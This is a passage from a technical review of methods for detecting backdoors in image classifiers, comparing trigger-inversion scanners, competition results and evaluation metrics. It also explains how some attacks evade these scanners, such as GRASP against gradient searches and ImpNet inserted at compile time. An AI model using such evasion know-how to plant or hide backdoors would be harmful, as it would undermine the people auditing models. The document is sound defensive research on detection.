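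DeBackdoor searches each target label separately and reports a backdoor if the cASR exceeds 95%. It does not compare labels, so it avoids the failures of the MAD on two-class models and all-to-all attacks. For an all-to-all attack, it runs the search on images from a single source class.

The upper limit on patch size replaces the size penalty. If the limit is too high, clean models also fail the test. This happened on MNIST, where some patches measured 10 × 10 pixels in a 28 × 28 image, large enough to redraw the digit. The AUC for patches was 0.9 on MNIST and 1.0 on the other three datasets, and every wrongly predicted target was the digit 8.

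### DeBackdoor's detection rates

Popovic and colleagues evaluated about 5,400 models, including 2,000 from a public competition. The table compares the detection rates of DeBackdoor and Neural Cleanse, averaged over four training datasets (CIFAR-10, GTSRB, MNIST and 20 classes of ImageNet). Neither method flagged more than 5% of clean models in any setting.

| Trigger | Source classes | Neural Cleanse | DeBackdoor |
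|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | all | 87% | 100% |
| Blended pattern | all | 82% | 97% |
| Colour filter | all | 30% | 98% |
| Patch | one | 13% | 97% |
| Blended pattern | one | 12% | 93% |
| Colour filter | one | 9% | 94% |

The black-box method did better than the white-box one because it searched for the right kind of backdoor, not because gradients are unhelpful. Neural Cleanse has no template for colour filters, and its standard search looks for a trigger that affects every class. The researchers also took most of the baseline figures from another paper.

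DeBackdoor perfectly separated clean models from those backdoored with WaNet or with LIRA, an attack that computes a faint noise pattern for each image. But GTSRB models with an all-to-all LIRA backdoor had an average cASR of 59.3%, so the 95% threshold would have missed at least 37% of them. Clean models averaged 10.2%. Popovic and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold for attacks that the template only approximates, but the defender would have to know that the attack is of this kind.

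### What each search assumes and how many queries it needs

None of the three papers gives a total number of queries, but their settings allow a comparison. The table shows how many queries each method needs to test one CIFAR-10 label, and how far it would get with the 320,000 queries that DeBackdoor needs for a full search. The B3D figure assumes batches of 32 images, and the AEVA figure leaves out the binary searches.

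| Method | Clean images | Queries per step | Steps with 320,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| B3D | 10,000 | 3,200 | 100 updates |
| AEVA | 400 | 72,000 | 4 gradient estimates per image |
| DeBackdoor | 32 | 32 | 10,000 candidate triggers |

The number of queries AEVA needs grows with the square of the number of labels, because it tests every label with images from all the others. On TinyImageNet, a single gradient estimate per image takes about 318 million queries to test the whole model. Guo, Li and Liu found that images from eight of the 200 classes were enough to detect most backdoors, which would reduce the total to about 13 million.

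On a local graphics processor, DeBackdoor's patch search took about a minute per label for the larger networks, so scanning all 43 GTSRB labels would take about 43 minutes. The same scan would take 38 hours through a remote service that answers 100 queries per second. If the backdoor might affect only one unknown source class, the defender has to search all 1,806 pairs of source and target classes, which would take about 30 hours even on the local processor.

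A template saves queries by ruling out most possible triggers in advance. B3D can find a patch of any shape but cannot represent a warped image. In tests by Popovic and colleagues, B3D did better than chance against WaNet only on MNIST, and AEVA performed close to chance throughout. The researchers attribute this to the methods' general-purpose searches, which do not suit an attack whose warping changes each image differently.

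The defender also has to choose the template without knowing the attack. Running several templates is safer but adds false alarms. If four searches each flagged 4% of clean models independently, together they would flag 15%. Templates sometimes catch attacks they were not designed for. DeBackdoor detected every model in which the trigger was a green meadow behind a ram, while Neural Cleanse detected none. Popovic and colleagues attribute such results to other working triggers that backdoor training often creates as a side effect.

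All three searches work only if a partly correct trigger has a measurable effect. An attacker who controls more than the training data can remove that effect. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* describes ImpNet, which inserts the backdoor when a compiler translates the finished network into machine code. The backdoor responds only to a very specific binary pattern in the input. If such a pattern had 100 bits, a random guess would succeed once in about $10^{30}$ attempts, and a guess with 99 correct bits would have no more effect than one with none.

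## Recovering triggers without clean images

Most trigger searches need clean images, though B3D can run on synthetic ones. Training data often contains personal information, so vendors rarely distribute it with a model, and a buyer who has all the weights may still have few suitable images or none. Researchers have tried using random noise, unrelated photographs and images reconstructed from the model instead.

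### What clean images contribute

A patch optimized to work on many different images cannot depend on the peculiarities of any one of them. When the search uses only a single image, an ordinary adversarial change is enough to reach the target label.

Sun and Kolter (2023), in *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers*, ran several searches on one clean image at a time and measured how often the recovered triggers worked. They used four models with backdoors from earlier research and averaged the results over ten starting images.

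| Attacker's trigger | Its own success rate | Neural Cleanse | Plain search | SmoothInv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polygon (TrojAI) | 100% | 12% | 36% | 88% |
| 30 × 30 square, two-class model | 54% | 16% | 54% | 88% |
| Nine-pixel pattern | 99% | 0% | 84% | 99.5% |
| Single pixel | 80% | 0% | 85% | 99.5% |

The plain search changes the pixels directly and limits the overall size of the change, without a mask or size penalty. SmoothInv, the paper's own method, does the same but averages the model's output over 40 noisy copies of the image. The noise disrupts fragile adversarial changes more than the planted trigger, so the gradients point more clearly towards the trigger.

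A shortage of images cannot fully explain why Neural Cleanse failed on the two smallest triggers, because the plain search reached 84 to 85% from the same single image. A likely cause is the size penalty, which keeps shrinking the patch after it fools the classifier on that image, while nothing requires the patch to work on any other.

SmoothInv's starting image does not have to be a photograph. On the model with the nine-pixel trigger, searches starting from a plain white image and a plain black image both produced triggers with a 100% success rate. But the method identifies the target label by checking whether the change also works on other images, so a defender needs more than one image to reach a verdict. Sun and Kolter also tried eight settings for each starting image and kept the one with the highest success rate. They left detection across many clean and backdoored models to future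 work.

### DeepInspect: generating both images and triggers

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *DeepInspect*, reconstruct substitute images from the model itself, much as the Trojan Attack does. For each label $t$, they adjust an input $x$ to minimize

$$1-f_t(x)+\text{AuxInfo}(x)$$

where $f_t(x)$ is the model's probability for $t$ and the optional second term holds any other constraint on the image. This is called model inversion. The resulting images need not look real to a person, because the model only has to classify them with confidence.

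DeepInspect then trains one generator $G$ for all labels. From random noise $z$ and a label $t$, the generator produces a change that DeepInspect adds to the reconstructed images. Its loss has three parts:

$$L=\mathbb{E}\big[-\log D_t(x+G(z,t))\big]+\gamma_1\,\mathbb{E}\big[(D_{\text{prob}}(x+G(z,t))-1)^2\big]+\gamma_2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\|G(z,t)\|_1-\theta)\big]$$

$D$ is the model under test. The first term rewards changes that produce the label $t$, and the last penalizes changes whose L1 norm exceeds a threshold $\theta$. Chen and colleagues describe the middle term as making altered images indistinguishable from the originals, as in a generative adversarial network. But $D$ is a fixed classifier that was not trained to tell real images from generated ones, as the discriminator in such a network is. The user sets $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ so that the triggers succeed at least 95%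 of the time.

DeepInspect compares labels by the penalty in the last part. As printed, the formula gives 0 for every change with a norm below $\theta$, so $\theta$ has to be low enough to keep the labels distinguishable.

The outlier test is the usual MAD test with a threshold of 2, but it calculates the MAD only from the values below the median, so a long right tail no longer inflates it. In the earlier lognormal example, with a median of 100, the cut-off rises from about 41 to about 46, and the share of clean norms below it rises from 0.14% to 0.45%. The one-sided test does not help with very few classes. With three labels, only one value lies below the median, so its index is always 0.67, as in a two-class model.

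Chen and colleagues tested five backdoored models and their clean counterparts, and averaged each index over ten runs. Every clean model scored below 2.

| Model | Labels | Index of backdoored model | Trigger success before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 3.59 | 100% | 7.4% |
| GTSRB | 43 | 3.15 | 98.9% | 8.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 1,000 | 3.82 | 98.3% | 9.4% |
| Trojan Square | 2,622 | 6.91 | 99.9% | 9.7% |
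| Trojan Watermark | 2,622 | 6.68 | 97.4% | 8.9% |

The repair retrained each model on correctly labeled reconstructed images, including some with generated triggers. Accuracy fell by at most 0.7 percentage points.

Chen and colleagues also ran Neural Cleanse on the same reconstructed images. On GTSRB it missed square triggers of 2 × 2, 12 × 12 and 16 × 16 pixels, while DeepInspect missed none. In the 2019 evaluation, Neural Cleanse had detected squares of up to 14 × 14 pixels using real images, so the reconstructed images may have made its search worse. Chen and colleagues add that the two methods performed comparably when both had clean data, which supports this explanation, but they give no figures.

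DeepInspect also detected MNIST backdoors whose trigger sends each image to a random choice among three or five target labels. This is surprising for a test based on the MAD. Five of the ten labels' values lie below the median, and the one-sided MAD depends on the third largest of their distances from it. If three of those five labels are infected, the third largest distance belongs to an infected label. Another label can then have an index above 2 only if its distance is almost three times as large, so at least one target must have been much farther from the median than another target.

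DeepInspect uses one generator for all labels, which saves time on large models. It was 9.7 times as fast as Neural Cleanse on the face-recognition models with 2,622 labels, but slower on MNIST and GTSRB.

Chen and colleagues call the method black-box because the defender needs only the input size, the number of labels and the model's confidence scores. But they minimize the inversion loss by gradient descent, and training $G$ also requires the gradient of $D$'s output with respect to its input. A defender could estimate these gradients from queries, as B3D does, but the paper doesn't describe how to do this or report query counts. As published, DeepInspect needs gradients but no images, and its repair step also needs the weights.

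### One image per class

Wang, Zhang and colleagues, a different group from the one behind Neural Cleanse, designed DL-TND to work with as little as one clean image per class. It compares two kinds of change for each label $k$:

- A universal change, with one mask and pattern for all images, has to alter the predictions for images of every other class but leave images of class $k$ alone.
- A per-image change has to move a single image from another class to $k$. The scanner searches for a separate one for each image.

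A planted trigger changes the predictions for almost all images, so without the condition on class $k$, the universal search for a clean label could also return the trigger. When $k$ is the target label, the trigger meets the condition because images of $k$ keep their label.

If $k$ is the target, both searches should exploit the same backdoor. DL-TND therefore applies the two changes to each image $x_i$ and compares the activations $r$ in the second-to-last layer:

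$$v_i^{(k)}=\cos\Big(r\big(x_i\text{ with universal change}\big),\ r\big(x_i\text{ with its own change}\big)\Big)$$

The label's score is the median, or another quantile, of these similarities. The similarities cluster near 1 for a target label and spread around 0 for other labels. The score does not depend on trigger size, so an unusually small patch does not by itself make a clean label suspicious.

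In their main tests, Wang, Zhang and colleagues examined 85 backdoored and 85 clean models trained on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and nine classes of ImageNet. They used five images per class, or two on GTSRB.

| Scanner and rule | Backdoored models detected | Clean models passed |
|---|---|---|
| DL-TND, threshold 0.7 | 82 of 85 | 84 of 85 |
| DL-TND, MAD test | 74 of 85 | 67 of 85 |
| Neural Cleanse, MAD test | 48 of 85 | 54 of 85 |

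The MAD rows are the fairer comparison because neither scanner needs a threshold chosen for its own scores. In those rows, DL-TND classified 83% of the models correctly, compared with 60% for Neural Cleanse. A fixed threshold of 0.7 raises DL-TND's accuracy to 98%, but a defender would need models already known to be clean or backdoored to confirm that this threshold suits a new network.

The method needs few images but runs many searches. With one image per class, it runs 10 universal and 90 per-image searches on a ten-class model. With two images per class, it runs 43 universal and 3,612 per-image searches on a GTSRB model.

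### Starting from random noise

For a defender with no images at all, Wang, Zhang and colleagues propose a second detector, DF-TND, which starts from random images or pure noise. For each starting image it searches for a mask $m$ and pattern $\Delta$ that strongly activate the neurons in the second-to-last layer:

$$\max_{m,\Delta,w}\ \sum_i w_i\,r_i(x')-\lambda\|m\|_1,\qquad 0\le w_i\le1,\quad \sum_i w_i=1$$

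The weights $w_i$ let the search concentrate on the neurons that respond most. Because the objective is linear in these weights, the best choice for any image puts all the weight on the most active neuron. The formula contains no target label, so the number of searches depends on the number of starting images, not the number of classes.

The detector then calculates how much the change raises each label's logit $f_k$, averaged over $N$ starting images:

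$$L_k=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[f_k(x_i')-f_k(x_i)\big]$$

It flags label $k$ if $L_k$ exceeds a threshold. The reasoning is that the trigger produces the strongest response in a backdoored network, so maximizing activation should raise the target label's score even when starting from noise.

In one backdoored model, the target class's logit rose by at least 600 for each of ten images, while no logit in a clean model rose by more than 10. The gap is evidently narrower in other models. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested ten models of each kind and report only that, for thresholds from 55 to 400, the detector finds more than 85% of backdoored models and correctly classifies more than 90% of clean ones.

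Weak backdoors are harder to find without clean images. When the attacker's trigger worked 30% of the time, the AUC was 0.82 for DL-TND, which uses some clean images, and 0.70 for DF-TND, which uses none. At a success rate of 65%, both scored 0.91.

### CLIP-Inspector: unrelated photographs

*CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) uses photographs that show none of the classes under test. Unlike the classifiers in the earlier tests, its models are built on CLIP, which converts an image and the name of each class into vectors and chooses the class whose vector is most similar to the image's. The vendor freezes both converters and trains only a small network that adjusts the text prompt for each image. An attacker can hide a backdoor in that network, where scanners that examine the image converter would not find it.

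For each candidate label $c$, CLIP-Inspector searches for a faint pattern $\delta$ over the whole image:

$$\min_{\delta}\ -\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\Big[l_c(x+\delta)-\max_{c'\neq c}l_{c'}(x+\delta)\Big],\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\frac{4}{255}$$

Here $l_c$ is the similarity score for label $c$. The set $X$ holds 1,000 unlabelled photographs, and the search makes one pass, or epoch, through them in 32 steps. A backdoored label should reach a low loss and a high success rate in that time. CLIP-Inspector expresses each label's loss and success rate in standard deviations from the mean over all labels, subtracts the loss from the success rate, and standardizes the difference again. It flags the model if any label scores at least 2.

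The published scores are hard to reconcile with this rule. With 50 labels, a standardized score cannot exceed 7, yet Jindal and colleagues list scores of up to 13.3 in one experiment. They must have computed those scores before the second standardization, so it is unclear whether they applied the threshold to the scores from before or after that step.

CLIP-Inspector was tested on one clean and four backdoored models trained on each of ten datasets. It classified 47 of the 50 models correctly, missing two backdoored models and wrongly flagging a clean one. It identified the right target label in 37 of the 40 backdoored models. The failures were on datasets whose classes the model already had difficulty telling apart, such as types of aircraft.

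CLIP-Inspector's AUC was 0.973, compared with 0.495 for an adapted Neural Cleanse and 0.687 for the two-variable search by Tao and colleagues. None of the four attacks used a compact patch, so these results do not show that Neural Cleanse needs more suitable photographs. One attack, BadCLIP, used a full-image pattern with the same 4/255 limit as CLIP-Inspector's search. The scan also covered at most 50 labels per model and always included the true target.

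Jindal and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 photographs. On BadCLIP models, the recovered trigger's success rate averaged 95% with 1,000, 89% with 500 and 60% with 100. But the method makes a single pass in batches of 32, so using fewer photographs also means taking fewer steps, 16 for 500 photographs and 4 for 100. Doubling the batch size with all 1,000 photographs also gives 16 steps, and the average was then 88.5%. The drop at 500 therefore probably comes from taking too few steps, and several passes through a smaller set might work as well as one pass through 1,000.

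### From a few images to none

The table compares what each method needs and what happened when its developers reduced or replaced the clean images.

| Method | Images needed | Access needed | With more or better images | With fewer or substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DL-TND | one or more per class | weights | AUC 1.00 (five per class) | AUC 0.96 (one per class) |
| DF-TND | none | weights | AUC 0.99 (clean images) | AUC 0.99 (noise) |
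| CLIP-Inspector | about 1,000 unrelated | weights | recovered trigger works on 98.6% | works on 95.3% |
| DeepInspect | none | gradients | attack success about 3% after repair | 7.4 to 9.7% |

The losses are small, as they were for B3D, which needs only probabilities. However, each row uses a different measure and different models. The DL-TND figures come from CIFAR-10 alone. The DeepInspect row concerns repair, for which *Turning a Curse into a Blessing* (2022) also uses images reconstructed from the model. None of these papers tests all four methods (DeepInspect, the two detectors by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, and CLIP-Inspector) on the same models.

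The closest thing to a shared test includes only one of these trigger-recovery methods, DF-TND. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a rival scanner, compares DF-TND with Neural Cleanse and MMBD. Neural Cleanse had the training images, while DF-TND and MMBD use none. The table shows the three larger datasets, with ten attacks on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB and seven on TinyImageNet.

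| Dataset | Neural Cleanse: detected | Clean flagged | DF-TND: detected | Clean flagged | MMBD: detected | Clean flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 53% | 18% | 20% | 5% | 33% | 29% |
| GTSRB | 54% | 13% | 21% | 9% | 41% | 18% |
| TinyImageNet | 70% | 16% | 27% | 2% | 34% | 16% |

DF-TND's detection rates are far below what an AUC of 0.99 would suggest. Many of the attacks warp images or use triggers that differ from image to image, whereas DF-TND's original tests used mostly small shapes and watermarks. Yu and colleagues also describe running it class by class, although the published formula has no target label, so they may have tested a different procedure. Neural Cleanse detected more backdoors than either method that works without clean images, but the three scanners also differ in what they search for. Running Neural Cleanse on the same models with real images, reconstructed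 images and noise would isolate the effect of the images.

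## Detection rates in independent tests and competitions

Most of the detection rates so far come from researchers testing their own scanner or attack. Competitions and shared benchmarks give several methods the same test, and in a competition the developers do not see the test models. The same scanner can also look excellent by one measure and useless by another.

### What the scores measure

Accuracy is the share of models that a scanner classifies correctly at a fixed threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) needs no threshold. For $n_b$ backdoored and $n_c$ clean models with scores $s$, it is the share of pairs that the scanner ranks correctly, counting ties as half:

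$$\text{AUC}=\frac{1}{n_bn_c}\sum_{b}\sum_{c}\Big(\mathbf 1[s_b>s_c]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf 1[s_b=s_c]\Big)$$

Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Cross-entropy applies to scanners that state a probability $p_i$ that model $i$ contains a backdoor. With $y_i=1$ for a backdoored model and 0 for a clean one, it is

$$-\frac1n\sum_i\Big[y_i\ln p_i+(1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\Big]$$

Lower scores are better. A scanner that answers 50% every time scores 0.69. The score has no upper limit, because the penalty keeps growing as a scanner becomes more certain of a wrong answer.

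Two hypothetical scanners each test 20 models, half of them backdoored. Scanner A assigns a 45% probability of a backdoor to every backdoored model and 30% to every clean one. Scanner B assigns every model either 99.9% or 0.1%, and is wrong about one backdoored model and one clean model.

| Measure | Scanner A | Scanner B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at a threshold of 50% | 50% | 90% |
| AUC | 1.00 | 0.90 |
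| Cross-entropy | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Smallest recovered trigger belongs to the target label | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Scanner A classifies every model as clean, so its accuracy is no better than guessing. But it scores every backdoored model above every clean one, and a threshold of 40% would remove all its errors. Scanner B makes only two errors, but it is so overconfident that its cross-entropy is the same as guessing. Limiting its probabilities to between 10% and 90% would reduce the cross-entropy to 0.33 without changing any verdicts. Scanner B also usually finds the wrong label, which matters only if the user wants to repair the model rather than reject it.

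The last common measure is the overlap between the recovered trigger and the attacker's. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *TrojanZoo*, an open platform for testing backdoor attacks and defences, divide the number of pixels in both masks by the number in either:

$$\frac{|O(m^o)\cap O(m^r)|}{|O(m^o)\cup O(m^r)|}$$

$m^o$ is the original mask, $m^r$ is the recovered one, and $O$ selects the pixels with non-zero values. If the search recovers a 4 × 4 square two pixels to the right of the original, the two squares share 8 of the 24 pixels they cover, so the overlap is 0.33 even if the recovered patch works every time. Like TABOR's area term, the definition needs a cut-off for faint pixels. Without one, all 1,024 pixels of a 32 × 32 mask from the official Neural Cleanse code would count, and a perfectly recovered 4 × 4 square would have an overlap of 0.016.

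### Hidden test models in TrojAI

The largest independent test of trigger inversion is TrojAI, an IARPA programme. For each round, evaluators at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology trained a new collection of models, about half of them with backdoors. They published one part for developers to learn from and kept the other two, the test and holdout sets, on their own servers.

Competing teams submitted programs, which the evaluators ran on virtual machines without network access. Reese and colleagues explain that sending the test models to the teams would have let people solve individual cases by hand. Teams could submit about every 12 hours, so they could still adapt to the test set by trial and error. The holdout set served as a check on this.

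The early image rounds used artificial traffic signs pasted onto street photographs. Many of the triggers were coloured polygons on the sign or in the background, but they often behaved differently from the white squares of the 2019 evaluation:

- Some worked only on one source class. The evaluators put the same polygon on images of other classes and kept the correct labels, so that the network learned to ignore it there.
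- Some worked only in a certain position or only in a certain colour.
- Some were photo filters, such as a sepia tone, that changed the whole image.

A model could contain up to four triggers. The standard Neural Cleanse search looks for one compact patch that works on every class, so it does not match several of these designs.

The evaluators also selected the models. They required high accuracy and made the networks as resistant to adversarial examples as was reasonable, so that planted triggers would be easier to distinguish from accidental weaknesses. For the February 2021 round, they used 1,583 models and left out 1,835 that missed the accuracy criteria or were surplus. A buyer may receive a less carefully trained model, on which false alarms could be more common. The Purdue team reported many natural triggers in the second round and attributed them to a lack of adversarial training.

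### Results for trigger inversion on image classifiers

Reese and colleagues give results for three teams that used trigger inversion: Purdue University, the research institute SRI International and Indiana University Bloomington (IUB). The table shows the AUC for the five image-classification detection rounds, with the cross-entropy in parentheses.

| Round | Test models | Purdue | SRI | IUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
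| June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 (0.30) | not listed | not listed |
| August 2020 | 144 | 0.91 (0.34) | 0.88 (0.47) | 0.71 (6.19) |
| December 2020 | 288 | 0.92 (0.32) | 0.91 (0.37) | 0.65 (1.54) |
| February 2021 | 288 | 0.90 (0.32) | 0.93 (0.34) | 0.61 (1.35) |
| September 2022 | 216 | not listed | 0.86 (0.48) | not listed |

None of these entries is the original Neural Cleanse. Purdue's image methods included K-Arm, which still searches for a small mask but changes the order in which it optimizes the labels, and Ex-Ray, a check for ordinary class features that Liu, Shen and colleagues added after the search. SRI developed Hu and colleagues' search for connected masks, which feeds its candidate triggers to a classifier trained on example models. The high scores show what later versions of trigger inversion can do with about a thousand example models per round, but they are not evidence that the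 2019 method, with its fixed threshold of 2, would have done as well.

Shen and colleagues, who developed K-Arm, found that a full Neural Cleanse search classified 72% of first-round models correctly. This is the closest available figure for the original method, but it is not independent because they ran the test themselves on published models.

IUB's August detector ranked models better than chance, with an AUC of 0.71, but its cross-entropy of 6.19 was about nine times as bad as always answering 50%. A detector that was 99% sure of the wrong answer for every model would score only 4.61, so IUB's must have been almost certain of some wrong answers. If it gave only two probabilities, one close to 0 and one close to 1, and was wrong about 29% of the models in each group, its AUC would be 0.71, and limiting the probabilities to 29% and 71% would reduce its cross-entropy to 0.60.

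TrojAI originally ranked teams by cross-entropy and set a target of 0.345, half the score for guessing. A detector that gives yes-or-no answers with well-chosen confidence needs about 89% accuracy to reach it. Teams spent considerable time adjusting their probabilities and learned to avoid extreme values. The evaluators later made AUC the main measure because they cared more about whether a detector could separate clean from backdoored models. The choice of measure can change the winner, as in February 2021, when SRI had the higher AUC but Purdue had the slightly lower cross-entropy.

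If half of the 144 test models in August 2020 were backdoored, Purdue's AUC of 0.91 has a margin of error of about 0.05. Its lead over SRI's 0.88 could therefore be due to chance, but its lead over IUB's 0.71 is too large for that.

A high AUC can also leave many backdoors undetected at a tolerable false-alarm rate. If the scores of clean and backdoored models follow normal distributions with the same spread, the detection rate depends only on the AUC and the chosen false-alarm rate:

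$$\text{detection rate}=\Phi\Big(\sqrt2\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC})+\Phi^{-1}(\text{false-alarm rate})\Big)$$

If the scores of clean and backdoored models are normally distributed with equal variance, a scanner with an AUC of 0.91 detects 60% of backdoored models at a 5% false-alarm rate. An AUC of 0.88 corresponds to 51%, and 0.71 to 19%. Real scores may not follow this pattern, but the calculation shows why an AUC of 0.91 does not mean that the scanner finds 91% of backdoors.

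The chance that a flagged model contains a backdoor also depends on how common backdoors are. At a detection rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, about 92% of flagged models would contain a backdoor if half of all models did, as in TrojAI, but only about 11% would if one model in a hundred did.

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competition, and report acceptable results in more than half of all rounds, including those for text and other kinds of model. They also note that the search assumes a consistent trigger that is small in the network's feature space, needs careful tuning, and often takes a lot of computing power. It can have difficulty with several triggers for one target label and with triggers that resemble ordinary data.

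### Detectors outside their own round

Purdue's AUC stayed between 0.90 and 0.92 over four rounds, although the evaluators intended each round to be harder than the last. Teams adapted their detectors to each new set of example models, so the steady AUC does not show that one fixed scanner would have worked in every round. To find out how specialized the detectors had become, the evaluators ran detectors of every kind, not only trigger inversion, from the second, third and fourth rounds on the models from all three.

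| Team and round of submission | On its own round | On the other two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Perspecta-PurdueRutgers, second | good | slightly useful on the third, poor on the fourth |
| TrinitySRITrojAI, second | good | slightly useful on both |
| ARM-UCSD, third | good | poor on both |
| TrinitySRITrojAI, third | slightly worse than ARM-UCSD | slightly better than ARM-UCSD |
| Perspecta-PurdueRutgers, third | good | several entries good on the second, none on the fourth |
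| TrinitySRITrojAI, fourth | good | not good on either |
| Perspecta-PurdueRutgers, fourth | good | some entries good on the second and fair on the third |

All three rounds used traffic signs and came within seven months of one another, so the differences between them are modest compared with a switch from traffic signs to faces. Reese and colleagues see progress in the later entries from Perspecta-PurdueRutgers, some of which worked on more than one round. Even so, a detector's score in its own round poorly predicts how well it will do on models from another source.

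The evaluators measured this transfer by cross-entropy, so the poor results have two possible explanations. A detector may have ranked the new models incorrectly, or it may have ranked them correctly but with probabilities that were no longer calibrated. A new threshold would help only in the second case. Publishing the AUC for the same runs would show how often each case occurred.

The evaluators also compared results on the fourth round's published models with results on its hidden test and holdout models. After a poor first attempt, Perspecta-PurdueRutgers submitted three detectors that did very well on the published models but poorly on the hidden ones. Its next entry did worse on the published models but better on the hidden ones, and passed the target. Results on the published models alone would have ranked this entry below the three earlier detectors.

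The evaluators did not find that teams scored much better on the test set than on the holdout set, so repeated submissions had probably not inflated the test results by much.

The accuracy of SRI's search for connected masks rose by about 10% with every tenfold increase in the number of models used to train its classifier. A company checking one purchased model will rarely have a thousand similar networks with known backdoors, so it should expect lower accuracy than in the competition.

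### Open benchmarks

When a competition hides its attacks, outsiders cannot easily see which attack defeated which scanner, and nobody can adapt an attack to a scanner. Open benchmarks allow both. One such benchmark, by Pang and colleagues, had implementations of 8 attacks and 14 defences by February 2022, including the defences Neural Cleanse, TABOR, DeepInspect and ABS. It uses five datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, GTSRB, ten classes of ImageNet and 20 classes of a face collection. Pang and colleagues train ten backdoored models for each attack and setting and average the results.

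For scanners, the platform measures the anomaly index, the L1 norm of the recovered mask and the overlap with the original trigger. All three describe how a scanner behaves on backdoored models, so they don't measure its false-alarm rate on clean ones. The average anomaly index also doesn't measure how many backdoored models the scanner detects. If five models had an index of 3.5 and five had an index of 1, the average would be 2.25, but a threshold of 2 would miss half of the models.

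The benchmark's written definition of the index divides by the MAD without mentioning the factor of 1.4826, but keeps the threshold of 2. It also uses the absolute distance from the median, so a label with an unusually large trigger would also have a high index. The official Neural Cleanse code includes the factor and ignores large triggers. Anyone comparing indices from the two should first check how the benchmark's code handles both points.

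The attack results from Pang and colleagues show why a benchmark has to measure how well each backdoor works. The table gives success rates for four of the eight attacks. Latent Backdoor trains the network so that its internal features for triggered images resemble those for images of the target class, and IMC optimizes the trigger and the model together.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 3 × 3 trigger, 80% transparent | ImageNet, 3 × 3 trigger, opaque | ImageNet, 7 × 7 trigger, 80% transparent |
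|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 72.4% | 90.0% | 11.4% |
| Trojan Attack | 91.5% | 95.2% | 11.6% |
| Latent Backdoor | 100.0% | 97.4% | 11.4% |
| IMC | 100.0% | 98.4% | 96.6% |

With ten classes, a trigger that does nothing would still appear to succeed about 10% of the time if the model's answers were spread evenly, so three of the attacks barely work in the last column. If a detection test counted these models as backdoored, a scanner that passed them as clean would score worse for missing backdoors that have almost no effect. Saying that a scanner "detects BadNets" is also too vague, because the attack's success ranges from 11% to 90% depending on the image and trigger.

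Retraining a model after the attack can matter just as much. When the platform's developers retrained all the layers of the CIFAR-10 models, the success rate of BadNets fell from 72.4% to 30.4%, while Latent Backdoor still succeeded 95.3% of the time. Scans before and after retraining can therefore test very different backdoors.

*BackdoorBench* (2024), another open benchmark, was created for a similar reason. It argues that different settings and the difficulty of reproducing earlier work have led to unfair comparisons and "misleading, biased or even false conclusions". It provides shared code, trained models and a public leaderboard.

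### Why reported rates differ

Studies often use different implementations of the same scanner. The versions of Neural Cleanse described earlier differ from the official code in the mask penalty, the schedule for λ, the length of the search, the scale of the anomaly index and the rule for flagging a label.

If a version leaves out the constant of 1.4826 but keeps the threshold of 2, the chance of flagging a clean model rises from 21% to 60% for a ten-label model and from 63% to 98% for a GTSRB model. These figures assume that the norms of clean labels are independent and normally distributed. Such a version would also detect more backdoors, so the mistake would look like an improvement in a study that reported only detection rates.

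The effect of the search settings is harder to predict. Wang and colleagues have seen several cases where configuring their code incorrectly led to poor detection. A low score for Neural Cleanse in someone else's paper can therefore reflect a weakness of the method, a poorly configured search, or both.

Developers who compare their own scanner with older ones also have an interest in the result. They usually tune their own carefully and may give the others less attention. They may also have to adapt the older methods to a task they were not designed for. For example, Purdue's ODSCAN, a scanner for networks that locate objects in images, averaged 94% accuracy on 594 models in its developers' tests, compared with 61% for six scanners adapted from image classification. ODSCAN also did well in the competition, ranking first in the February 2023 round with an AUC of 0.93, but no similar result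 confirms the figure for the adapted scanners.

Time limits can also force evaluators to shorten the older method's search, which means they are no longer testing the method its developers described. Reese and colleagues report that existing scanners such as Neural Cleanse and ABS took an average of 50 hours per model on the object-detection task, while the competition allowed 10 minutes.

Many studies test too few models to estimate detection rates precisely. With the ten models per setting in TrojanZoo, a scanner that misses a quarter of backdoored models on average would still have about a 6% chance of detecting all ten. Random initialization of the search or the training can easily produce a difference of one or two models between scanners.

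The share of poisoned training images may matter too, but the evidence conflicts. *Pick your Poison* found that backdoors became easier to detect when the attacker poisoned more images. The TrojAI evaluators found the opposite in the February 2021 round. They inferred this from decision trees trained to imitate 14 successful detectors. This method is indirect, and it relied on about 300 models from roughly 900 million possible combinations of settings, so the trees could have attributed the effect of another setting to the share of poisoned images.

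Most tests use attacks that are not designed to evade the scanner. Pang and colleagues found that attackers who adapt to a particular defence can often evade it. GRASP, a technique from TrojAI researchers, is designed to do this against trigger inversion. The usual search works because the model's output changes little around an image that carries the trigger, so the gradient can guide a nearly correct patch towards a working one. GRASP alters the training so that small deviations from the trigger change the output more. Its developers report that it evades gradient-based searches while the backdoor remains effective. A detection rate measured on ordinary BadNets models is therefore weak evidence of how a scanner would do against an attacker who uses such a technique.

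### Which findings other groups have reproduced

Several groups, including Dong and colleagues and Yang and colleagues, have confirmed that Neural Cleanse can detect small patches that make a classifier assign images from every class to one target label. The tests in the TABOR paper are the main exception.

Neural Cleanse raised no false alarms on clean models in the 2019 evaluation, but it flagged clean models in later tests by Dong and colleagues and by Tian and colleagues.

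Researchers still repeat the claim that an index above 2 means a probability of more than 95%. Pang and colleagues apply it to labels, and Qiu and colleagues to whole models. But in Qiu and colleagues' experiments, only three of the five models that Neural Cleanse flagged were backdoored. Five models are too few to estimate the true share of flagged models that are backdoored, but those experiments don't support a figure of 95%.

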